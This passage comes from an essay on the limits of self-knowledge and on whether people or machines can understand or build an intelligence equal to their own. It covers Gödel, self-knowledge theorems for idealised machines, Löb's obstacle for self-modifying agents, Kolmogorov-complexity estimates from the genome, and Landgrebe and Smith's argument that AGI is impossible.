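Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he concluded from his theorems that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

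To see why, suppose that some program lists everything people could ever prove about whole numbers, and that everything on the list is true. The corresponding formal system has a Gödel sentence, which is true but not on the list. People can never prove this sentence, and they can't prove its denial either, because the denial is false. Mathematicians can turn the sentence into a question about whether a certain equation has a whole-number solution, and people could never answer that question. If there is no such program, no machine matches what people can prove.

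Gödel favoured the view that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think he had proved it. He said that if a program produced everything people can prove, they could never know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct. But they might still find the program by studying the brain. He thought it conceivable, though far beyond the science of his day, that physiologists might establish that the brain is a Turing machine and discover exactly how the part that does mathematics works.

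The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in a 1967 reply to Lucas. He argued that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that a person is a Turing machine whose program is so complex that she cannot establish what it is.

Later logicians worked out how much self-knowledge a machine can have. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows. The list might include "1 + 1 = 2" and also "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The machine knows the laws of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it knows whatever follows from things it knows, and everything on its list is true. For short, it is truthful. The logicians found that:

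- A truthful machine cannot know both that it is truthful and exactly which program it is. William Reinhardt proved this in the 1980s.
- A truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which. Reinhardt conjectured this and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.
- A truthful machine can know exactly which program it is, without knowing that it is truthful. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, showed how to construct one.

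Reinhardt's result is easiest to see in Alexander's version. Suppose the machine knows that it is program number e. Gödel's method supplies a sentence S of arithmetic that is true exactly when S is not on the list printed by program e. The machine knows that this list contains exactly what it knows, so it knows that S is true exactly when it does not know S. If S were false, the machine would know S and so would know a falsehood. A machine that knows it is truthful can rule this out and conclude that S is true. But then it knows S, which makes S false. A machine that does not know it is truthful can conclude only that S is true if the machine is truthful, which leads to no contradiction.

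Alexander uses Kleene's theorem to construct a machine that knows its own program. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms that includes the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. Another program can list everything that follows from these axioms, and its number, f(n), depends on n. By Kleene's theorem, there is an n for which program n and program f(n) produce the same list. For that n, the statement about the machine's program is true. The other axioms are also true, so Alexander can prove that the machine is truthful, although the machine cannot prove this itself.

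Benacerraf's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption. According to Alexander, proofs that a machine cannot know its own program, including Benacerraf's, assume in some form that the machine knows it is truthful. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) notes that Reinhardt's result can be summarized as "a machine cannot know its own code". This summary omits the assumption, which makes it easy to overlook.

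The last section argued that a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency will contradict herself. Carlson's machine avoids this contradiction because its language is limited. It can state that it knows a given sentence, but it cannot form a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". If it knew its own program, it could translate "I know" into arithmetic, and Gödel's method would then produce such a sentence. People can talk about their own sentences freely, so they may not be able to have the self-knowledge that Carlson's machine has.

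These machines are also idealised. They are never wrong, and they know every consequence of what they know, which no person does. Someone who accepts that some of her mathematical beliefs may be false already lacks the knowledge that Alexander's machine must lack, so these theorems don't rule out her knowing her own program in full.

### Why a parent might outrank its child

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, comes closest to proving that no mind can build its equal. Suppose a truthful AGI, X, creates another truthful AGI, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X is then more intelligent than Y by a particular measure. He gave a fully formal version earlier, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019).

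The measure is based on programs that print programs. Each program's rank is an ordinal, and the ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. A program that stops without printing anything has rank 0. A program that prints only that one has rank 1, a program that prints only the rank 1 program has rank 2, and so on. A program that prints all of these, one after another for ever, has rank ω, the first ordinal after all the finite ones. A program that prints only the rank ω program has rank ω + 1. In general, a program's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of everything it prints. A program has a rank only if everything it prints has one, so a program that prints itself has none, because its rank would have to be greater than itself. An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program it knows to have a rank.

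The proof works as follows:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing the highest-ranked programs it can think of. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints the same list. X does not have to run Y to do this.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list has a rank. X therefore knows that P has a rank too.
3. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of everything on Y's list, which is Y's score.
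4. X's score is greater than the rank of any program that X knows to have one, including P. So X's score is greater than Y's.

A descending series of ordinals always ends, so if each AGI in a line knew the next one's code and knew that it was truthful, the line would have to stop after finitely many generations. Alexander compares this to a principle in Darwin's work, that no organism fertilises itself for ever without an occasional cross with another. AGIs could avoid the limit in a similar way if two parents each wrote half of the child's code and kept it secret from the other. If the parents trusted each other, both could trust the child, but neither would know its whole code, so the proof would not apply.

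The measure covers only one kind of ability. Alexander suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it than intelligence, and a child with a lower score could still be faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems. He argues that reaching high ordinals requires creativity and the ability to generalise. That is plausible, but a researcher who wanted a machine to run a business or cure a disease would not care much about its score.

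The proof also assumes that the parent knows the child is truthful. A truthful AGI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy will be as intelligent as the original by any measure. But as Alexander points out, the parent can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it was truthful itself, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out. Alexander's theorem therefore shows only that an idealised mind can't build its equal while knowing that the result is truthful.

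AI developers do not have that knowledge. They have every number in a trained model, but they know that the model sometimes gives false answers.

### Building a successor without a proof

People can build a machine without first proving that it is as intelligent as they are. It is easy to write a program that outputs every possible program in order of length. If any program is an AGI, this program will eventually print it, even if its author knows nothing about intelligence. The method is impractical because the list is astronomically long and most of it is useless. But it shows that the self-understanding argument cannot prove that building an AGI is logically impossible.

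Builders do not have to copy themselves either. Even if a woman could never discover her own program, a simpler program might do everything she can. She might also learn to build one by studying other people's brains, since the limits on self-knowledge do not prevent her from knowing someone else's program, or her colleagues from knowing hers.

Someone who printed every program would still have to recognise the AGI among them, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program C could correctly tell whether any given program was an AGI. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, behaves like a known AGI. The new program is an AGI exactly when P stops, so C could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. The mathematician Henry Rice generalised this result in 1953. If some programs have a property and others lack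 it, and the property depends only on what a program does, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

*The Relativity of AGI* applies Rice's theorem to self-improving AI. It argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else, and that schemes in which an AI certifies itself or its successor as an AGI are therefore ill-posed. The second claim does not follow from the first, because Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. A self-improving AI would need to be right only about the successors it was considering, and it might choose designs that were easy to check. Even if the second claim were true, it would not prevent an AI from building a successor, and the paper grants that an agent may improve its performance on the tasks it observes.

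The proof also has a gap. The paper defines AGI relative to a fixed budget of time, memory and computation, whereas Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for ever. Running P first, as in the example above, could use up the whole budget. If there were a finite number of tasks, each with a time limit, a certifier with enough time could run the agent on all of them.

Researchers have made similar claims about whether an AI is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no procedure can determine, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard. But they add that engineers could build models that provably meet the standard by combining operations already proved to meet it. Similarly, programmers can guarantee that a program will stop by using only loops that run a fixed number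 of times. Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should design safety into a system rather than try to impose it on a finished model.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this does not help with systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can in principle be verified, though in the worst case this would take an impractical amount of computation. But he argues that no algorithm can determine from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

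This conclusion is too strong if it is about individual systems. For example, a heating controller might rewrite its own target temperature every day but be able to choose only values between 18 and 21 degrees. Its behaviour would keep changing, but anyone could prove that it would never aim for 30 degrees. An AGI would be far harder to analyse, and engineers may never find a useful proof that one will stay safe. The lack of a proof would matter to anyone who wanted a guarantee before switching an AGI on, but it would not stop people from building one.

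Logic does cause trouble for an AI that refuses to build anything until it has a proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system F, that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that follows the same rule, the agent cannot check every future action individually, because it cannot foresee them all. It has to prove in advance that any action the successor can prove serves the goal really does serve it. Since the successor also uses F, this means F has to prove that whatever F proves about such actions is true.

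A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Löb showed that if F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F already proves S. If F proved that conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1". Gödel's second theorem is a special case, because proving "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that F is consistent. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor can approve only one that is weaker still. As in Alexander's theorem, an ability declines with each generation because each agent must know that its successor can be trusted.

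Agents that settle for less than proof may avoid this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected benefit would keep its properties as it modified itself. Even an agent that insists on proof could improve itself to some extent. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the new code would serve its goal better. It would have to pass up any improvement that it could not prove to be one, but a human programmer could try such a change if it looked promising.

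## Whether the brain is too complex for people to understand

George Edgin Pugh wrote in a 1977 book that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) traced the saying to this book, in which Pugh credited it to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, and dated it to about 1938. People who quote it usually mean that the brain has too many parts for anyone to work out how it functions. The theorems in the last section are different because they limit what minds of any size can know or prove about themselves.

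As an argument about capacity, the saying amounts to this:

1. To build a machine as intelligent as a person, people must first understand the brain.
2. To understand something, a brain has to hold a model of it, and a more complex thing needs a larger model.
3. The human brain is so complex that a model of it would not fit into a human brain.
4. A simpler brain would need a smaller model, but it would also have less room for one.
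5. So no brain can understand a brain like itself, and people cannot build a machine that is their equal.

Step 4 assumes that as a brain gets simpler, its room for models shrinks at least as fast as its complexity. Computers are a counterexample. A computer with twice the memory can hold twice as much information but is barely harder to understand, because the extra memory is more copies of the same circuit. So whether the human brain has room for a model of itself depends on how much of its complexity is repetition, which we can't learn by counting its parts.

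### Counting synapses and lines of code

The brain does have a daunting number of parts. The computer scientist Peter Kassan wrote in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006 that the cerebral cortex has about 30 billion neurons and about a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) synapses, the connections between neurons. Other estimates of the number of synapses are ten times lower. Kassan added that a realistic model of a single synapse would need at least ten thousand numbers.

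Kassan then estimated the size of a program that simulates the cortex. Even with one line of code for each synapse, it would have 10<sup>15</sup> lines, 25 million times as many as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million. The lowest error rate on record for software was about 2.5 errors per "function point", a unit of about 125 lines. At that rate the program would contain 20 trillion errors. Large projects also fail more often than small ones. According to figures Kassan cites, about two in three projects of 12.5 million lines fail. He concluded that the chance of completing a project as large as a brain simulation was "effectively zero".

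He conceded that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse, but said the distinction was unimportant. His estimate does depend on it, because the error and failure rates come from projects in which people wrote the code, and they do not apply to numbers that a machine measures or learns. A program that counts words for a spam filter is the same length whether the users' mail contains a thousand different words or a hundred thousand. Large language models contain billions of numbers that nobody typed in.

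Kassan also thought that nobody could test such a system. A grid of just 8 by 8 black or white squares has about 18 billion billion patterns, so no one can check a network's response to each of them. But no one can check a word processor on every possible document either, and people still learn from tests whether it is good enough to use. His figures are a good argument against typing in a brain synapse by synapse, but they have little bearing on a program that grows or learns its connections.

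### Short descriptions of large objects

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, regardless of how many parts the object has. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another.

A million zeros have very low Kolmogorov complexity, since "print 0 a million times" is enough to produce them. A program of a few lines can calculate the first million digits of pi, even though they look random. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that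 saves more than ten bits.

The size of the genome is some evidence of whether the brain is more like the digits of pi or the coin tosses. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome amounts to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and, on the lower estimate, about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a list that gave only the receiving neuron for each synapse would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome.

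So the genome cannot list the brain's connections. It can contain only rules for growing them, and the remaining detail comes from chance and experience. The particular results of chance cannot be essential to intelligence, because identical twins have different synapses and can both be intelligent. Experience matters a great deal, but a machine could also learn from experience. The calculation is therefore a much better reason to hope that people can write a learning program than that they can write the knowledge by hand, because most of what an adult knows is not in the genome.

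Michael Nielsen tries to narrow the figure further in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference relates to the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that is about 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. He thinks that one person might never understand all of it, but that a group of specialists could.

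A person working full-time could read 25 million words in a year. But Nielsen's figure covers only the part of the human genome that chimpanzees lack, and he acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what the two species share. It is safer to count the whole genome, which is fifty times as long and would take a working lifetime to read.

Whether the brain has even simpler principles is an open question. Nielsen describes an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the structures normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond to flashes of light. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways, although the tests of the ferrets' vision were crude. But the AI pioneer Marvin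 Minsky pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and argued that intelligence comes from this diversity rather than from a single principle. Nielsen replies that common principles may have produced the different regions, but he doubts that anyone will find an intelligent program of under a thousand lines.

### What the genome leaves out

A short program can produce a complex result if the system that runs it already contains much of the necessary information. One line of code can draw a map of the world if the programming language comes with a library of coastlines. A genome similarly depends on a living cell, and later on a growing body in a womb and then in a family. John von Neumann suspected as early as 1948 that genes do not completely describe what they produce and contain only "general pointers, general cues". If so, 775 megabytes understates what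 a designer would need to know. Kolmogorov complexity varies between languages by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter, and the interpreter for a genome is an egg cell and the chemistry that makes it work.

The objection is sound, but it is hard to say how much it adds. The egg builds most of its machinery from instructions in the mother's DNA, and a mouse's egg contains much the same machinery but does not produce human intelligence. The genome also includes many instructions that a software designer could leave out, such as how to make kidneys and fight infections. The genome's length could therefore overstate the task as well as understate it.

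A short description may still be unintelligible, which is a more serious difficulty. Mathematicians struggled for decades to tell whether certain Turing machines with two symbols and five states ever stop, even though each machine's complete table has only ten rules. They settled the last cases in 2024. Similarly, someone who had read the whole genome would still have to work out what it does. The genome calculation shows that the instructions for growing an intelligent brain could be of a manageable size, but not that people could find or understand instructions that work.

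### Whether a maker can make something more complex than itself

Some people doubt on more general grounds that a mind could design its equal, because they think a maker must be more complex than what it makes. Von Neumann explained the appeal of this idea in his 1948 lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*. If machine A can build machine B, A must in some sense contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to interpret and carry out that description. A should therefore be more complex than B. But animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simpler ones.

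His self-copying machine explains how this is possible. One part can build any machine it receives instructions for, including machines larger and more complex than itself, because the instructions supply the extra complexity. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can copy themselves or "even construct higher entities". According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he wanted to know what evolution requires, and mere copying interested him less because crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex. In his design, the instructions can also describe a by-product, and an accidental change to that part of the instructions passes to the next generation without stopping the machine from reproducing.

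This leaves open where the instructions for a more complex machine come from. In one sense the original principle is correct. If a program runs without any outside information, its output as a whole cannot have a Kolmogorov complexity much greater than the program's own length, because the program is a description of the output. A designer who learned nothing from the world would be under the same limit. Human designers are not under this limit because they can read, measure and experiment. Evolution also gains information from the environment, because organisms that do worse in it leave fewer descendants.

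The limit also doesn't apply to each part of the output. The short program that prints every possible program will eventually print some far more complex than itself. Picking out a good one takes information, which a builder can get by testing. Complexity is also a poor guide to ability, since a chess program that beats its author may be much simpler than the author's brain.

Von Neumann thought it inconceivable that people could build anything as complex as the human nervous system without a very advanced theory of automata and information. Trained models are evidence against at least the general idea, because engineers built them without understanding most of how they work.

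### Problems that may be closed to human minds

The arguments so far concern how much a mind can hold, but the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a limit on the kinds of idea it can form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, but presumably no monkey will ever have the concept of an electron. Human minds are also products of biology, and McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to grasp everything. A mind may even recognise a problem that it can never solve.

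McGinn applied this to consciousness. He argued that a natural property of the brain, with nothing miraculous about it, explains why people have experiences, but that people can never grasp this property. One of his reasons is that a theory of how brains produce experiences would presumably tell us what it is like for a bat to find its way by listening for echoes, and people cannot form a concept of an experience so unlike their own.

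Even if McGinn is right, people might still be able to understand intelligence. A programmer can write software that locates a moth from its echo without knowing what that is like for a bat. McGinn himself distinguishes the two questions. He mentions the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of behaviour might also be permanently mysterious, and says that consciousness seems to him a mystery of a different order. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) note in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that his list of closed problems consists of the relation of mind to body, the self and free will.

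Someone who believes general intelligence requires consciousness could try to extend the argument to AGI. They would also need to show that people cannot build what they cannot explain, even though parents produce conscious beings without a theory of consciousness.

McGinn later suggested why some problems are closed to us. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarises his conjecture that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that combine according to laws. He claims that consciousness does not break down in this way. But a computer program consists of simple operations that combine according to rules. If some program is a general intelligence, then McGinn's theory implies that it is the kind of thing human minds should be suited to understanding, although it may still be too large for them to understand.

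### Teams, notation and instruments

Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn, Chomsky and others who share their view ask what a brain can do without help, which matters little in science. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. No one can model the climate in their head, so climate scientists use mathematics and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists collectively do. To show how easily one can underestimate such aids, Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who studied humans 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that brains adapted to slow, medium-sized objects could never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now teach the subject to students.

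They also distinguish having an accurate theory of something from finding the theory intuitive. Mathematicians can calculate how many edges a four-dimensional cube has even if they can't picture one. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, which many of them find baffling. An accurate theory is enough for building a machine. Engineers have to allow for the curvature of space-time in satellite navigation, but they don't need to visualise it.

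This undermines step 3 of the argument from capacity, because the model of the brain does not have to fit into one brain. A thousand neuroscientists can divide it among themselves and store the rest on computers. Someone could restate the argument for a whole civilisation, but they would then have to show that the brain is too complex for all the world's people and computers together, and synapse counts are far from sufficient evidence of that.

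However, every division of labour requires people to coordinate, and some questions may need one person to see many facts together. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect research to become gradually harder, and think a sudden halt is less likely. They do not claim to have ruled out a halt, but they argue that anyone who says a problem is permanently closed must show that no combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, could help with it. That standard is demanding, and perhaps no one could meet it. A sceptic who claimed only that a solution is unlikely would still need some evidence of how fast the work is slowing down.

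### Building a brain-like system without understanding the brain

The first step of the argument from capacity, that builders must understand the brain, is also doubtful. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes rejects that step even though he accepts much of the pessimism about neuroscience. He expects that people will in practice never understand how the brain does some useful things, because evolution uses whatever works, including side effects that an engineer would avoid. One of his examples, taken from a history of neuroscience, is a group of about thirty neurons in the stomach system of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have mapped the group's connections and studied it for decades, but still cannot fully explain how it works.

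The circuit's function, however, is simply to produce a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could do in one line of Python. He generalises that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can understand what it does and why that helps, and can write code that does the same without having to copy the mechanism. He therefore thinks that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, such as holding a conversation or inventing technology. A feature of a worm's neurons might be an accident, or it might help in a situation that arises once in five generations.

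One reader objected that Byrnes was comparing the algorithms of human intelligence with the molecular details of the worm. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, and Byrnes says much the same in his clarification. He says it is feasible to explain how a nervous system produces a particular set of behaviours, but not to explain everything evolution designed it to do. His main argument requires only an explanation of the first kind.

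The weak point is the assumption that people can describe a function if it is useful. A rhythm is easy to specify, but von Neumann suggested that the ability to see that two things look alike may not be. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their outlines or with only shading to indicate them, and the definition grows longer with each case. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the ability. He thought it possible that the simplest description of the whole ability is a diagram of the connections in the visual part of the brain. The ability's Kolmogorov complexity would then be about as great as the circuitry's, and programmers would have no short specification to implement.

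Byrnes partly answers this objection by limiting his claim mostly to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. Its designer would have to describe how it learns to recognise shapes, but it could learn the shapes themselves from data. Programs that recognise objects in photographs already work this way, without anyone having written a complete definition of a cat. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolution has stored instinctive reactions. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, with no simpler rule to explain it. If general intelligence depended on many such instincts, his argument would be much weaker. He admits that his optimism about the neocortex is partly a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists know more than he does and expect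 the work to take centuries.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives more general reasons to think that people can understand intelligence. It is part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their most interesting argument is that intelligence shows regularities. Roughly the same genes produced the brains that made stone axes and the brains that invented nuclear reactors. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for reactors in particular, so the brain must have some ability that applies to many tasks. Humans might instead have needed a separate brain region for each task, much as bees can build hives but not dams. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this general ability that intelligence has a pattern to find.

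That is a good argument against the idea that intelligence is only a huge collection of unrelated tricks. It does not establish that the pattern is short, because thirty Bibles of rules could also support a general ability. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a large language model may have no complete and short description, since the same behaviour might come from machinery in a thousand different places. They compare intelligence to fire; chemists understand what burning is, though nobody can predict the path of each ember. A person who understood intelligence in this sense still could not explain every connection in a particular brain.

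They also point out that scientists once thought that chemistry and physics could never explain life. This is a useful warning against assuming that what people can't yet explain can never be explained. But it is limited evidence that people can understand the brain, because people notice the mysteries that science has solved, and no one can yet say which of today's unsolved problems will remain unsolved.

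### Not yet understood, or impossible to understand

Much of the evidence that people cannot understand the brain shows only that they have not done so yet. Kassan ended his article by contrasting fifty years of AI with the first fifty years of powered flight, by the end of which jets had broken the sound barrier. Fifty years without success is evidence that a problem is hard and that the methods of the time were inadequate. But people would have seen the same fifty years of failure whether the solution was sixty years away or did not exist.

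The complaint that nobody understands the brain can mean that neuroscientists together know too little about it, or that no one of them can take in what they know together. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni separates these meanings in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018). He supposes that neuroscientists know a thousandth of what there is to know. To learn the rest in 200 years, their knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year, which he thinks realistic. But no single scientist could absorb all that knowledge, so he predicts that a neuroscientist in 2118 will still say that she does not understand the brain.

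Yarkoni also thinks some questions have no compact answer. Neuroscientists keep looking for the core function of the "default mode network", a set of brain regions that become more active when people are left to think about whatever they like. He argues that they already know which kinds of thinking go with its activity, and that there may be no simpler explanation to find. If intelligence is like this, people might one day have an accurate account of it, and even a working program, and still feel that they were missing something, though that need not bother an engineer.

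A sceptic who claims that people can never understand the brain would need to show that no sufficiently short or well-organised account of it exists. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s is an obstacle to showing this. It states that a sound formal system cannot prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit, which depends on the system. Suppose that a system with short rules proved that some object had no description shorter than a billion bits. A short program could search the system's proofs for the first one of this kind and print the object it was about. That program would itself be a description of the object far shorter than a billion bits, so the system would have proved something false.

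Scientists could gather strong evidence that the complete wiring diagram of a brain has no short description, for instance by trying to compress it and failing, but they could not prove it from ordinary axioms. The evidence would also apply only to that particular brain, including details that came from chance and experience. A simpler system might be just as intelligent.

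## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022) that people will never reproduce human intelligence on a computer. In their view, the brain belongs to a class of systems that mathematics cannot describe well enough for anyone to copy, however powerful computers become. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. They defend this conclusion in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) against two theoretical objections and against the rising test scores of AI systems.

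### Complex systems and logic systems

Slightly shortened, the argument of the book is:

1. An AGI must be at least about as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer such a machine is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, meaning that it reproduces their behaviour.
3. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
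4. People cannot build such models of complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations. A computer chip has billions of parts, but it is a logic system because engineers designed it to behave predictably. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems:

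- Their parts and boundaries change over time.
- They contain different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic, a property explained below.
- They draw energy from outside, so they do not settle into equilibrium.
- Their behaviour depends on their surroundings, and the line between system and surroundings keeps moving.
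- They are chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

All living things have these features, and so do societies and languages.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and claim only that people cannot turn those laws into a usable model of a brain. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism, and their argument does not require a soul or anything else non-physical. Unlike Penrose, they do not look for new laws that a computer could not simulate.

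### A bet that most players lose

Of the seven features, the 2026 paper relies most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die rolled 6,000 times and 6,000 dice rolled once will both average about 3.5. Let X<sub>k</sub> be the result at step k of a single history, and let E[X] be the average over all possible histories. In an ergodic process,

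(X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>n</sub>) / n → E[X] as n grows without limit.

In a non-ergodic process, the average over a single history may never settle down, or it may settle on a different value from E[X].

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes everything she has on the toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth over all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In the long run she will get about as many heads as tails, so her wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

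Suppose everyone starts with £100. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, but someone who has thrown 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. Only about one player in seven has more than £100, and a few very lucky players hold most of the money. The share of players who are ahead keeps shrinking as the game continues.

### From the bet to machine learning

A learning program searches for a model that makes few errors on the training examples. Statistical theory gives some assurance that the model will also make few errors on later cases, if those cases come from the same source with the same probabilities. For example, a spam filter that correctly sorts 99 per cent of a large sample of this year's mail should do about as well next year if the mail is similar, but there is no such assurance if spammers change their style.

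Landgrebe and Smith argue that training data can never be representative of human intelligence. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, they say, so later conditions will always differ from those in the data. One of their main cases is conversation, in which speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their goals.

However, a process can be non-ergodic without any change in conditions, as in the bet, where the coin stays the same throughout. A learning program that watched a few hundred rounds could work out that heads and tails were about equally likely, and predict that most people who kept staking everything would lose almost all of it. It could also recommend staking only a quarter of one's wealth each round, which turns the typical loss of 5 per cent into a gain of about 0.6 per cent. A short program can do all this, even though the player's wealth would still be non-ergodic.

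Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this. They warn that the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack its regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. If so, the obstacle to a learning program would be the lack of patterns, and non-ergodicity alone does not show that patterns are missing. Human behaviour has plenty of them, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that large language models partially model a complex system and produce mostly correct syntax.

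Even if conditions change, a program might still work, though this is no longer guaranteed. The programmer of the spam filter can retrain it every week, and some of what it learned from the old mail will probably still be useful. To prove that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every program, including programs that never stop learning, would cope much worse than people do. They don't show this, and they don't calculate how much data or computing time the learning would take, which an argument from intractability would require.

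### Approximating any function

Some people who believe in AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which is about neural networks. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of it in 1989. They showed that a network with a single layer of units between its input and its output can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, provided that the function's inputs stay within fixed limits and the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, some network should be able to approximate it.

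Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite number of examples would find it. They are right, so the theorem cannot establish that people will ever build an AGI.

They also object that the theorem assumes fixed limits and a stable function, whereas complex systems keep meeting new kinds of situation and may have no stable function to approximate. This objection is less convincing, because a new situation may be only a new input to the same function. The right answer to "Are you coming?" changes from one conversation to the next, but the rule for choosing it may stay the same if its input includes the whole conversation and everything the listener remembers.

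### Simulating any physical system

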